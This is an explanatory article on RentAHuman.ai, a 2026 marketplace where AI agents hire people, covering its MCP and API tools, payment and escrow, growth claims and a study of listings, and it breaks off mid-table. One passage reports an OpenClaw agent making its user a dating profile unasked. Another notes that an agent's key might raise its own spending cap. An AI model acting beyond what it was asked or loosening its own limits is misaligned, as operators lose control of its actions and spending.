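# RentAHuman.ai, the platform where AI agents hire human workers

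## What RentAHuman is and how it began

RentAHuman, also written RentAHuman.ai, is an online marketplace where AI agents can search for, hire and pay people to do things that software cannot, such as collecting a package, photographing a shop or attending a meeting. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his cofounder Patricia Tani opened it on 1 February 2026. People who want work (here called workers) create a profile with their location, skills and hourly rate. Whoever posts a task is called the requester, and a public task with a price is called a bounty.

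Much of the early press interest came from the reversal of roles. After years of warnings that AI would take people's jobs, AI was now supposed to hand them out, as Becher (2026) put it in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People can also hire workers through the site. As of 3 December 2026, visitors to RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, can choose a worker themselves or let an agent choose.

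### Agents, APIs and the Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and uses software tools by itself to pursue a goal over many steps. A language model alone only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a program that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as web search, email or a payment service. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or somebody stops it.

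Every agent also has an operator, the person or company that sets it up, gives it a goal and funds it. Operators differ widely in how much they let the agent decide. One might tell an agent to find out which of ten cafés has the shortest queue and let it work out how, while another might dictate a job advertisement word for word and have the agent post it.

AI agents use outside services largely through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send requests to another. A travel site, for example, sends an airline's system a route and a date in a fixed format and gets back seats and prices, without anyone having to click through a page. Each service has its own format, so a programmer has to write a separate connection for each one.

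The Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes much of that work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published it as an open standard in November 2024. A service that supports MCP runs a server that lists the actions an agent can take there, describes each in ordinary language, and specifies the details the agent must supply. The agent's software fetches the list and shows it to the model, which can then use the service without special code.

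Developers connect an agent to RentAHuman through the site's MCP server or its API, Becher writes, and the agent can then search a directory of people by location and hourly rate. For the agent, this is much like calling any other outside service, except that a person carries out the request. Liteplo uses the comparison to promote the site, writing in his founder's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* of "turning humans into API's endpoints". An endpoint is the address at which a program accepts requests.

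### OpenClaw and Moltbook

RentAHuman needs AI agents that can act with some freedom, and in early 2026 many people had just acquired one through OpenClaw. OpenClaw is free, open-source software for running a personal AI agent, first published by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and connects to an outside model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. Users send it instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram or Signal, and can give it access to their email, calendar and other accounts. By 2 March 2026, the project had 247,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. One of its maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for people who could not run a command line.

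The software changed its name twice in the week before RentAHuman opened. Steinberger renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and then to OpenClaw on 30 January. RentAHuman's launch notice on the product-announcement site Product Hunt, titled *RentAHuman.ai*, used all three names: "ClawdBots, MoltBots, OpenClaws welcome." Below it, a commenter named Rohan Chaubey wrote that such agents can get money from the people they serve, and predicted that they would eventually earn their own and hire their own teams.

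Some of these agents did things nobody had explicitly asked for. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to sites for agents. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on an experimental dating platform and was screening possible matches. So in February 2026 it was plausible that an agent might hire a stranger without being told to.

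Moltbook is an internet forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. Under its rules, only AI agents may post and comment, and people may only read. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. The forum became famous for posts in which agents seemed to philosophise or conspire, but journalists later reported that people had steered many of the best-known posts and that a human could post there directly.

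### Gig platforms and Mechanical Turk

A gig platform is a website or app that connects people who want a single job done with people who will do it for a fee. It usually treats the workers as self-employed and keeps a share of the price. TaskRabbit mostly offers local errands and odd jobs, while Fiverr and Upwork offer work that freelancers can deliver online, such as design or translation. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) likened RentAHuman to a bare-bones version of Fiverr and Upwork. Becher compares it with Fiverr and TaskRabbit and says the difference is the client, since on RentAHuman software can find and book workers and pay them from its own digital wallet.

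Software had been sending work to people for two decades by then. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, having first built it to label product data on its own shopping site. According to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, the name refers to a historical automaton that appeared to play chess while a hidden person guided the moves. Businesses and researchers used the service to hand out "Human Intelligence Tasks", small jobs such as transcribing speech, labelling data, answering a survey or sorting products into categories. These often paid only a few cents each and became an important source of data for machine learning, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*.

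A customer's program could send out thousands of such tasks and collect the answers without anyone speaking to a worker. Amazon advertised this as "Human intelligence through an API", a description that also fits RentAHuman. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it "artificial artificial intelligence", as The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* recalled. Mechanical Turk had more than 500,000 workers by Amazon's count. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, after operating alongside RentAHuman for eight months. Amazon gave no specific reason, but TechRepublic pointed out that AI systems had been taking over some of the simple data work.

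RentAHuman is less new compared with these predecessors than its publicity suggests. The jobs it advertises typically require someone to be in a particular place, whereas Mechanical Turk's were done at a screen, but TaskRabbit had been sending people to particular places for years. The real novelty would be an agent deciding for itself to hire someone. On Mechanical Turk, a person worked out beforehand which tasks to send and wrote or bought a program to send them. An agent can, at least in principle, encounter a step it cannot do, judge that a person could do it, and hire one. This decision is the hardest part for an outsider to observe, because a request from an agent that made its own decision can look exactly like one from an agent that followed an order, or from an ordinary script with no language model in it.

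### The launch

Liteplo had worked on cryptocurrency infrastructure projects, TechStory reported. He studied computer science at the University of British Columbia, where he met Tani, who later worked on LemonAI, a startup for AI agents, before RentAHuman. Wilkins retells these details from the pair's interview with WIRED in *Man Letting AI Rent Human Bodies Says Elon Musk Is His Hero*. Liteplo traced the idea for RentAHuman to his travels in Japan, where customers can rent a companion to play a boyfriend or girlfriend.

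He built the site in about a day and a half by vibe coding, which means describing the software to an AI model and letting it write the code. He wrote in the announcement post that he had launched the site "last night" and that more than 130 people had already signed up. They included a model from the subscription site OnlyFans and the head of an AI startup.

RentAHuman's first slogan was "Robots need your body", although few robots were involved. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* listed some of the earliest tasks, including reviewing an Italian restaurant, fetching a registered package from a post office and holding up a sign in a crowded place. Workers were to be paid in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick, like Moltbook, but one that touched on a real limit of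 language models, which have no access to the physical world. Researchers who think that advanced AI must learn through a body usually have a robot in mind, whereas RentAHuman proposed using human bodies.

By March the homepage had the lines "AI needs your body" and "AI can't touch grass. You can." Both are aimed at people looking for work. The December homepage is aimed first at customers, with the heading "Your next task, handled" above a line about agents hiring people. "Give your AI a body" comes further down.

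The founders' statements about the future of work are not quite consistent. According to Becher, both are certain that the singularity will come, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and develops beyond human control, and they expect software to take over entire categories of work before then. Liteplo told WIRED that he had written in his journal that AI was "a train that has already left the station" and that he would have to sprint to get on it. He also said he would like people to appreciate, before that future arrives, how much they can do that AI cannot. Tani said people "would love to have a clanker as their boss" because it would not yell at them. "Clanker" is slang for a robot or an AI.

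In its pitch on the Y Combinator page, however, the company says it believes AI "will create demand for more human work, not less". The two forecasts are compatible if the new work lasts only until machines can do it too. One job listed in the pitch is recording household chores to train robots, which would presumably help machines reach that point sooner.

Y Combinator, an American investor that gives money and advice to young startups in groups called batches, accepted RentAHuman into its Spring 2026 batch. Its entry for the company lists San Francisco as the location, a team of three, and Liteplo as the only active founder. The entry does not mention Tani, whom Ars Technica and Becher named as cofounder in February and March. By the time of this entry, the company was describing work beyond errands, including collecting data for AI and robotics firms and an experiment with a laundromat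 managed by AI.

### Who was doing the hiring

Even friendly early accounts hedged on whether AI agents were doing the hiring themselves. Robotics & Automation News first said that autonomous agents post jobs on the site, but a few sentences later attributed the browsing and posting to AI agents "or the humans controlling them". Andy Sen, chief technology officer of the software company AppDirect, told the same outlet that autonomous agents were the future of online interaction "even if it is mostly a stunt". Wilkins, in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*, described a bounty board meant for agents that had filled up with people.

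To judge RentAHuman by its own description, one has to know whether agents were really hiring people, and for what. That requires knowing how its tasks came about and what became of them. A large number of job-seekers shows only that many people wanted paid work. A bounty posted under an agent's name shows little more, since a person may have chosen the task, written the text and put up the money. Nor does a posted bounty mean that anyone got the job.

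## How an agent hires a person, step by step

An agent can hire someone on RentAHuman in two ways. It can search worker profiles and book a particular person, or it can post a bounty and choose among the people who apply. According to Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents*, from February 2026, customers had both options in the site's first month, and an agent could use either on its own once someone had connected it. Becher describes the bounty as the fallback for when no single candidate stands out.

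RentAHuman explains both routes in the manual for its MCP server. Pkg Stats' page on the *rentahuman-mcp* software package has the text for version 1.12.0, from May 2026.

### Direct hires and open bounties

For a direct hire, an agent can start a conversation with a worker, agree on terms and then create what RentAHuman calls a personal bounty, a task for one named person with a price, a deadline and written criteria for completion. The agent can also skip the conversation and use a tool called "rent_human", which creates the task and assigns the worker in one step. Some workers also list services with fixed time slots. The agent looks up the free slots on a given date and reserves one, and the operator pays to confirm it.

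An open bounty is visible to everyone. It can offer 1 to 500 spots, one per worker, and the requester accepts applicants until the spots are full. In its manual, RentAHuman gives the example of ten people holding promotional signs in Times Square for two hours at $75.

A direct booking made with a valid API key starts as "confirmed", with no pending stage. This status shows that the requester has placed the booking, but not necessarily that the worker has agreed to it. According to Becher, workers can turn down requests.

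Agents that connect to RentAHuman through MCP cannot set up long-running data-collection programmes. Only an approved partner can do that, and workers join the programmes through the website.

### The website, the API and MCP

Requesters can reach the platform through the website, the API or the MCP server. On the website, a person can complete the whole process without an agent. The December 2026 homepage divides the process into four steps, called Prompt, Match, Proof and Payment. The requester describes the task, the place and the evidence they want, then chooses a worker, reviews the evidence and releases the money.

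The API is for programs. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues and rates companies' APIs, has indexed nine operations from RentAHuman's published specifications. Two, listed under the *Rentahuman Humans API*, let a program search for people and request a single profile. Four, under the *Rentahuman Bookings API*, let it create a booking, list its bookings, check the status of one and update it. The other three, under the *Rentahuman Wallet API*, let it get a report of what it has spent, read the limits on its wallet and change them.

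Six of these nine operations only retrieve information. The other three create a booking, update one or change the spending limits. In its overview of RentAHuman, API Evangelist recommends that a person approve one of the nine before an agent carries it out. RentAHuman does not have to enforce this advice to developers.

The MCP server offers a larger set of similar functions. An agent can search for workers, read their reviews, exchange messages with them, post and cancel bounties, accept or reject applicants and open disputes. The sample search in the manual is for people skilled at "Opening Jars" who charge no more than $50. The search tool's listed terms are skill, rate and name. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which examined the platform in February, found that programs could also search by location through the API.

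RentAHuman has also tried to make the sequence easy for a model to follow. Each reply to an agent includes a field called "next_steps", which names the next request to make, so an agent that has just posted a bounty does not have to work out the procedure from the documentation.

An agent can open its own account without an operator logging in. It supplies a name and an email address and immediately receives an API key, the secret code that identifies it in later requests. Alternatively, the agent can ask for a pairing code, such as RENT-A3B7, which its operator enters on the website to link the two. Some actions require more than registration. For example, an account must pass verification before it can create additional API keys.

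In February, the platform's server added a prefix to the poster's account number that showed whether a listing came through the website, the API or MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar used these prefixes to sort the listings they collected, about two thirds of which came from the website. They call the API and MCP the programmatic channels. The prefix doesn't show whether a person or a program posted the listing, since a person can send a request with an API key and a program can operate a web browser.

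### An invented example: three photographs of a shopfront

The following hire is invented. Its steps follow the December homepage, with details from the manual and the API specifications.

A paint company has sent a poster to a hardware shop in Columbus, Ohio. A paint company employee, the operator, tells the company's agent to find out by Friday whether the poster is in the shop window, and allows it to spend $40. The agent finds no recent picture of the shop online. The model then writes a request to search RentAHuman for people in Columbus who offer photography, and gets back a list of profiles.

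The agent could book three of these people directly, but it can't tell who will be near the shop before Friday, so it posts a bounty: "Photograph the front of the hardware shop at 210 Mill Street on Thursday between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The whole window must be visible." It sets the price at $10 and the number of spots at three, because a single photograph might be old or show the wrong shop. The price is per worker, so the bounty will cost $30 in total.

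Five people apply. RentAHuman reports each application to the agent through a webhook, an automatic message to a web address that the agent's software monitors. The agent reads the applications, looks up the applicants' profiles and reviews, and accepts three of them. The bounty's status changes from "open" to "partially filled" after the first acceptance and to "assigned" after the third. RentAHuman then automatically rejects the other two applicants.

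The $30 now goes into escrow, where the platform holds it until the requester approves the work. The manual describes this deposit only for direct hires, and we assume here that an open bounty works the same way. RentAHuman sends the agent a link to a Stripe payment page, and the agent forwards it to the operator, who pays by card.

On Thursday the three workers go to the shop and upload their photographs. One picture shows only half the window, so the agent messages that worker, and she goes back to take another. The poster is visible in all three final pictures. The agent approves them, RentAHuman releases $10 for each worker and deducts its cut, and the agent tells the operator that the poster is up.

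| Step | Person on the requester's side | What the worker can see of the requester |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Must act, by setting up the agent and giving it a goal and a budget | Nothing |
| Search | Can be absent | Nothing |
| Listing | Can be absent, but may write or check the text | A display name, a self-declared type and whatever the text reveals |
| Applications | Can be absent, but may read them | The same, plus any messages |
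| Choice | Can be absent, but may choose instead of the agent | An acceptance or a rejection |
| Deposit | Must normally act if the payment is by card | Nothing more about who is paying |
| Proof | Can be absent, but may inspect the photographs | Any request for a better photograph |
| Approval and release | Can be absent, but may approve instead of the agent | The payment |

The paint company does not appear in the right-hand column. The workers would learn of it only if the agent mentioned it in the listing or in a message.

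Apart from the original instruction, the deposit is the step where the operator is hardest to leave out, because a card payment page is designed for someone with a card and the authority to use it. The wallet may remove this obstacle. According to API Evangelist, the requester can set a spending cap, an alert and an automatic top-up, with amounts of up to $100,000, and can also clear these settings. An operator who had funded the wallet and switched on the top-up could presumably let an agent make repeated hires without being asked to pay each time. The cap would then be the main financial safeguard, and a weak one if the agent's own key also allowed it to change the cap.

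So the platform can support a hire in which nobody on the requester's side acts after the first instruction, but such hires do not seem to be typical. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reported in October that, according to Liteplo, people who manage or use agents post most of the tasks.

### Proof that the work was done

The requester decides what counts as proof. A personal bounty has a field for completion criteria. The manual's example is an order for ten product photographs on a white background, each at least 3,000 pixels wide and high. Such criteria suit an agent because its software can measure an image and its model can describe the contents.

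Location is harder to check. Becher writes that workers supply "proof of presence", typically a photograph with a location tag or a cryptographic timestamp, and that the agent reviews it before payment. A cryptographic timestamp can show that a file existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the worker photographed the right scene. Location tags can be edited with free software. In its manual, RentAHuman describes photo, video and document uploads but no cryptographic check, so some photographs may come without one.

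In the shopfront example, three independent photographs are probably better evidence than one photograph with a location tag, because all three workers would have to be mistaken or dishonest in the same way for the evidence to mislead. Hiring more people is a simple and cheap way to check, at $10 each.

### How payment changed after the launch

At the launch in February 2026, agents searched for workers by skill and location, booked a task and paid in stablecoins. The Biggish's *RentAHuman.ai lets AI agents hire humans via API for physical tasks* reported that 324 people were available and five agents were connected. Stablecoins are convenient for software because a program that holds the key to a digital wallet can send money by itself, whereas a bank will normally want a person or a company as its customer. But workers needed their own wallet and a way to convert the coins into ordinary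 money.

RentAHuman soon added other payment methods, and by March workers could be paid in cryptocurrency, through Stripe or in platform credits, according to Becher. In the May manual, requesters pay through Stripe. In July, API Evangelist listed cards and the stablecoin USDC as ways to fund escrow. On its December homepage, RentAHuman promises to release money from escrow after approval but doesn't name a currency or payment method.

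Cards and bank transfers make the site easier for most people to use, but they also subject it to banking restrictions. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer says that when he signed up as a worker, he learned that bounties were not available in his country. He points out that the people who could use this kind of income most may be those least able to collect it, because their countries are under sanctions or have few links to international banks.

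In March, workers could list themselves for free or pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, Becher reports. Requesters paid no subscription. RentAHuman took a share of each completed payout, so a worker on a $10 bounty received less than $10.

### When escrow protects the worker

Escrow is meant to protect both sides. The worker knows the money exists before starting, and the requester knows the worker won't receive it until there is something to review. Escrow also helps the worker if the requester stops responding, which can easily happen if the requester is an agent that someone has switched off. In the manual's example of a personal bounty with a deadline of 1 April, RentAHuman pays the worker automatically on 3 April if the requester has done nothing.

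A requester who is dissatisfied can open a dispute before then, which freezes the money until a RentAHuman administrator has reviewed the case. In the manual's sample dispute, the photographs have distracting backgrounds and their resolution is too low. An agent can file a dispute by itself, with a category and a written description. Neither the agent nor its operator has to discuss the matter further, so the worker then depends on the administrator.

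None of this protects someone who does the work before the requester has accepted them. In a test by Mehta and Deshkumar, one of them applied for a bounty that asked people to follow an Instagram page, followed the page and sent in a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application and never paid. The page had gained a follower, but no payment was due because there had formally been no hire. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost" and consider it a flaw in the design of the escrow. One test cannot show how often this happens, only that the platform allowed it in February.

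The later upload feature carries a similar risk. For some photo, video and document tasks, the requester can have people upload their files immediately instead of writing an application. If the paint company's agent had chosen this setting, all five people might have gone to Mill Street and photographed the shop for only three spots. The requester would have seen all five people's finished work before accepting anyone. It would matter a great deal to the workers whether the $30 was already in escrow and whether the requester had to give a reason for rejecting a usable photograph.

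Customers with enterprise accounts are another exception. Standard accounts pay into escrow in advance for a direct hire, but enterprise customers pay only after confirming that the work is complete. During the job, the worker is extending credit to the customer, without escrow in the usual sense, and relies on the customer's promise and RentAHuman's willingness to enforce it. This may be quite safe with a large company that has a contract with the platform.

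A worker on a standard direct hire is protected once the money is in escrow. On an open bounty, it is safe to start only after the requester has accepted the application and the deposit has arrived. An application alone gives the worker no claim to the money, however much work went into it.

### What a verification badge shows

Worker profiles can carry a badge for identity verification. On its December homepage, RentAHuman advises customers to check a profile's verification before choosing someone, but it doesn't explain there or in the manual what it checks. At most, the badge shows that the account belongs to a real person with a particular identity. Reviews from earlier requesters, if the worker has any, are more useful for judging whether the person is skilled and reliable.

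The company also uses "verified" rather loosely. In March, workers paid monthly for a verified account. In July, API Evangelist described the platform as having more than 650,000 "verified humans", which sounds like the whole directory. It seems unlikely that so many people had subscribed, so the word probably meant different things in the two places.

Bounties can have a badge too. Mehta and Deshkumar saw the label "certified" on several listings they had classed as abusive, so workers would have been wrong to take it as a sign that somebody had vetted the task, at least in February.

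### What the worker knows about the requester

Each listing has a field for the type of requester, but in February workers could not use it to tell whether they were dealing with an agent. The entry was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, including every one that had come in through the API or MCP. The requester's software can fill in this field itself. In the manual's sample bounties, the entry is "clawdbot", an early name for OpenClaw. In October, according to iProfesional, identification still depended on what each user declared.

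Display names are no more reliable. One account that posted through MCP appeared at different times as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". A worker who saw "Claude" might reasonably have thought Anthropic's model was the employer, but anyone can type that name.

RentAHuman gives each installation of its MCP server a cryptographic identity. The software creates a pair of keys, one secret and one public, and derives the agent's identification number from the public key. The company writes in the manual that this makes the agent impossible to impersonate. A signature made with the secret key can show that two requests came from a holder of the same key, but not whether that holder is a language model, a simple script or a person. The same installation can also create as many new identities as its user likes.

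Workers may not learn the purpose of a task either. In Porto, someone offered €9 for walking in circles in front of the town hall for ten minutes and filming it, iProfesional reported. The listing gave no reason, but someone completed the task. In Budapest, a worker earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job" in Hungarian and English. The artist Peter Weiler had posted the task to try out the site for an art project.

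## The company's own figures and what it sells

Almost all published figures on RentAHuman's size come from the company. Liteplo announced the first, and journalists and researchers copied most later ones from a counter on the homepage. These figures mainly count people who want work. Figures for completed jobs, customers and income are much rarer.

### Growth from February to December 2026

Liteplo claimed more than 130 sign-ups on the opening night and then 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder. Wilkins reported the site's own count for the news site Futurism in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies* and later in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* and *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human*.

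| Date in 2026 | The company's count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 February | More than 130 | The Decoder |
| About 3 February | 10,000 | The Decoder |
| 4 February | 73,000 | Wilkins |
| About 10 February | 377,000 | Wilkins |
| Mid-February | More than 470,000 | Wilkins |
| 20 February | 539,000 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| 11 March | More than 590,000 | Becher |
| Late March | More than 660,000 | Wilkins |
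| July | More than 776,000 | JURIST |
| 3 December | More than 787,000 | RentAHuman |

The count rose by roughly 50,000 a day between 4 and 10 February. From late March to July it rose by about 1,000 a day, and from July to December by fewer than 100 a day. By 20 February it was already more than two thirds of the December figure.

The early numbers are rough. Becher says the site had 1,000 workers the day after it got its first 130, and gained another 145,000 a day later. That would make the 4 February total about twice what Wilkins saw. API Evangelist's July figure of more than 650,000 was probably out of date, since the company's count had passed 660,000 in March.

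The general picture is still a rush in February and very little growth after July. But the totals are net figures, so if RentAHuman deleted fake or duplicate profiles during the year, they understate how many people joined.

### What a profile count measures

A profile shows only that somebody filled in a form. That person may have lost interest, may not live where the profile says and may never have applied for a job. One person may also have several profiles.

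The company's total may include people who were not really looking for work and could not have got any. The Iranian lawyer, for example, writes in JURIST that he had signed up mostly out of curiosity, and he could not get bounties in his country.

The rates on profiles are also a poor guide to what people want to earn. The site sets the rate to $50 an hour by default, and many users seem to leave it there, Wilkins writes.

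RentAHuman's December homepage advertises "100+ countries on profiles". This refers to the countries people have entered in their profiles and is not a guarantee that a customer can find someone in each one. The listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February covered 46 countries.

A more useful measure would be the number of people who applied for a job or answered a message in the past month and can receive payment where they live. RentAHuman could presumably calculate this from its records, but the homepage does not show it.

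### Where the figures of 83 profiles and 13% came from

Two much smaller numbers circulated in February as evidence that the company had inflated its count. Landes wrote in *Rent-a-Human* that "researchers" had found only 83 visible profiles on a site that claimed more than 70,000 people. He also wrote that only 13% of users had connected a cryptocurrency wallet, but he didn't say who had counted.

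The figure of 83 profiles comes from Futurism, where Wilkins reported that he and his colleagues could see 83, including Liteplo's, under the site's "browse humans" tab when the company claimed over 73,000. The "researchers" were therefore probably these journalists. In a summary at the top of his article, Landes also called the profiles "active", but Wilkins had written only that they were visible.

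Wilkins's observation shows that an ordinary visitor could not confirm the company's figure, but it is weak evidence that the other profiles did not exist. The page may have loaded only some of them, or the search may have been broken. Liteplo had built the site in a hurry, and when someone reported faults that week, he replied that Claude was trying to fix them, according to Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs*.

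Gizmodo also named Altan Tutar, cofounder of the cryptocurrency company MoreMarkets, as the source of the 13% figure. He could have calculated it from outside the company, since worker profiles included wallet addresses, as Mehta and Deshkumar found later that month. But Gizmodo didn't say how or when he arrived at the figure, or how many profiles he examined, so nobody can repeat the count.

If Tutar was right, about 9,000 of the 70,000 people then registered could have received payment immediately. Gizmodo took the low share as a sign that most people had joined for the novelty. That is plausible, but people might also reasonably wait for a job before setting up a wallet. The share of people with wallets stopped being a useful measure of commitment once RentAHuman added other ways to pay workers.

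### Far more workers than work

Gizmodo reported that the platform had about 70 connected agents and 70,000 people for hire in its launch week, or one agent per thousand people. This ratio was the first comparison of supply and demand, but it is a weak measure of the amount of work because one agent can post many tasks and people can post tasks without an agent.

The number of bounties on the homepage went from a few dozen to over 11,000 in less than a week, according to Wilkins. On 18 February, Semafor reported that the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements. We Got This Covered's *Terrifying new website lets AI rent humans to run its errands* treated a figure of nearly 11,500 as work the platform had already handed out.

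Both readings were probably wrong. On 20 February, the homepage counter showed 12,049 "total bounties", but Mehta and Deshkumar received only 303 listings when they requested all the public ones through the API. They added up the spots in these listings, got exactly 12,049, and inferred that the counter showed spots. They could not confirm this because RentAHuman's documentation didn't explain how the company calculated the number.

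Two five-digit numbers are very unlikely to match exactly by coincidence. The inference would also explain the counter's sudden jump in the first week, since a single listing can offer 500 spots and two dozen such listings would add 12,000.

Mehta and Deshkumar's description of the counter as a total for the platform's entire history is less convincing. In March, Becher put the number of bounties at 11,300, and a running total could not have gone down. If her figure was current, the counter covered only the listings on the site at the time.

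RentAHuman.ai had 539,000 registered workers, or about 45 for each of the 12,049 spots and 1,800 for each of the 303 listings. The figure per spot overstates a worker's prospects because many of the spots belonged to a few mass jobs, such as following a social media account for $1. The figure per listing is more accurate for someone hoping to be sent on an errand, but it still understates the competition. Only 168 of the listings were still open, which makes about 3,200 workers for each open listing.

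Wilkins found people advertising their own services on the bounty board, including a Swiss architect and a man in Miami who offered to mix rap recordings for $30 an hour. These advertisements might have counted as bounties, and so as demand for workers, although they offered no work.

The number of listings had grown by late spring. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) searched RentAHuman and a smaller competitor, Human Pages, on 31 May and retrieved 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. He removed promotions, offers of services and posts that asked nobody to do anything, which left 779. Slightly more than half of these were marked "cancelled".

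YeckehZaare's search was not exhaustive, so there may have been more listings. Even so, RentAHuman had at least 660,000 profiles by then, or more than 670 for each listing he found. Similar sites did no better at attracting customers. A third marketplace, GoHireHumans, had no jobs on 31 May. In August it had four, and Human Pages had none open.

Tani said people had fulfilled more than 5,500 jobs by 11 March, according to Becher. That would be roughly one job for every hundred registered workers in the first five and a half weeks. The figure is hard to reconcile with February's listings, where requesters had filled very few of the spots. Direct bookings, which never appeared on the public board, could explain some of the difference, as could a rush of hires in the three weeks after Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data. Tani may also have counted each spot on a mass listing as a separate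 job.

### The claim of $20,000 a month

In his Y Combinator founder profile, Liteplo writes that RentAHuman reached "500k users and $20k MRR in 2 weeks". MRR is monthly recurring revenue, the income a company expects each month from subscribers. The user figure is roughly right, since the count was between 470,000 and 539,000 in mid-February. There is no similar public record for the revenue.

In March, Becher described two sources of income, the workers' $9.99 subscription and the company's share of payments. If the subscription cost the same in February, about 2,000 subscribers, or one user in 250, would have brought in $20,000 a month. That share of users is plausible for a site with so much publicity.

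The share of payments seems a less likely source. Becher doesn't say how large it was, but at 10%, workers would have had to complete $200,000 worth of jobs a month. Income from single jobs also isn't, strictly speaking, recurring revenue. So if the claim is accurate, most of the money probably came from people looking for work rather than from customers offering it.

Calling the revenue "recurring" was also optimistic after two weeks, because no monthly subscriber had yet reached a second payment. Many people might have paid once, waited for a job and cancelled. To check the claim, an outsider would need the payment processor's February records, net of refunds, and the number of subscribers who renewed in March. The value of completed jobs and RentAHuman's share of it would show how much of the revenue came from the marketplace.

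Liteplo was not yet treating the site as his main business. According to We Got This Covered, he posted on X that he could probably turn it into a product and raise $1–2 million in a week, but had "bigger fish to fry".

### What RentAHuman sold by December

On 3 December 2026, the title of RentAHuman's homepage was "Hire humans for any task". The page listed five things a customer could start:

- **Sign campaigns.** Workers hold a customer's sign on a busy corner. A picture of the planning tool shows a map of foot traffic in San Francisco beside a campaign budget.
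- **Design comparisons.** People choose between versions of a design. RentAHuman sells this through a separate site, taste.store.
- **Data collection.** The company offers to "collect human data on autopilot".
- **User testing.** People try out an app or website for its developer.
- **Any other task.** The customer writes a bounty and sets the price, as before.

A link at the bottom of the page, "Karens for hire", leads to another site. "Karen" is slang for someone who complains loudly and demands to see the manager.

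The company seems to have based some of these products on jobs that were already common on the site, making them easier to order. Gizmodo reported that holding a sign was the most popular task in the launch week. It was still the usual job in late March, when Wilkins compared the platform to a guerrilla marketing service. He also saw listings for finding bugs in new software, which is close to user testing.

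Data collection is closer to the original idea that AI needs people to reach the physical world, but the customer is more likely to be an AI company than an AI agent. The company's launch text on Y Combinator's page lists recordings of household chores for training robots, photographs taken inside shops, and finding people for a video shoot. The company names no customers and gives no prices or quantities.

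### The laundromat managed by AI

The same launch text mentions "operational experiments like an AI-managed laundromat". RentAHuman describes both the laundromat and the data-collection work as live deployments, which it says help it learn how agents hire and coordinate workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong.

A laundromat would be a reasonable place to test an agent as an employer. The customers operate the machines themselves, and an agent could hire people one job at a time to clean the floor or repair a dryer. But so far RentAHuman has only used the laundromat as an example in a sales pitch. The company doesn't give its location or opening date, or say which model manages it. It also doesn't explain whether the agent sets prices and chooses workers or only sends reminders to a human manager, and it reports no results. The experiment could be a good test if the company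 published the agent's decisions, its spending and every instance of a person stepping in.

### Who the customers are now

RentAHuman's customers are probably mostly people and firms, some of whom use agents to place their orders. The company's own wording has also shifted toward human customers. RentAHuman says in the mission statement on its December homepage that it connects what workers can do "with people who need it", and the link for agents is near the bottom of the page. However, the preview text for links shared on X still describes the site as an MCP server for AI agents.

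Businesses were part of the sales pitch from the first week. On 4 February, Liteplo wrote on X that "real companies" were using the site to advertise. Gizmodo pointed out that the company in his example was one he worked for. In late March, Wilkins found chores that a person had plainly posted, including a request to pick up supplements and then do the laundry at the poster's home in San Francisco.

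The labels on the listings agree with Liteplo's statement, reported by iProfesional, that people post most of the tasks. Of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare kept from his search in May, 676 (87%) had a requester labelled as human, 72 as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". YeckehZaare warns that these labels come from users or the platform and do not prove who designed or controlled a task. As in February, some of the listings labelled human may have come from agents.

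The 72 listings appeared under only 20 display names, and one name accounted for half of them. The same name appeared on 13 listings labelled human.

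## What a study of 303 listings found

The most detailed evidence of what requesters posted in RentAHuman's first weeks comes from Mehta and Deshkumar, who retrieved 303 public listings through the site's API on 20 February 2026 and posted their paper three days later. They approached the platform as a security problem. For years, bot owners have paid people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that many websites use to keep bots out because they are easy for people and hard for programs. Mehta and Deshkumar suspected that a marketplace with an API would let a program buy much more than a solved puzzle, including tasks done in person at a particular address.

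The data included each listing's text, price, status, posting time and number of spots, and how many people had viewed it and how many had applied. Private messages and direct bookings do not appear on the public board, so the study covers only part of the platform's activity.

### How the listings reached the site

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the listings by the prefix on the poster's account number. The fill rate in the last column is the share of offered spots for which the requester had accepted a worker.

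| Route | Listings | Share of listings | Views | Applications | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 67.3% | 389,421 | 21,393 | 1.1% |
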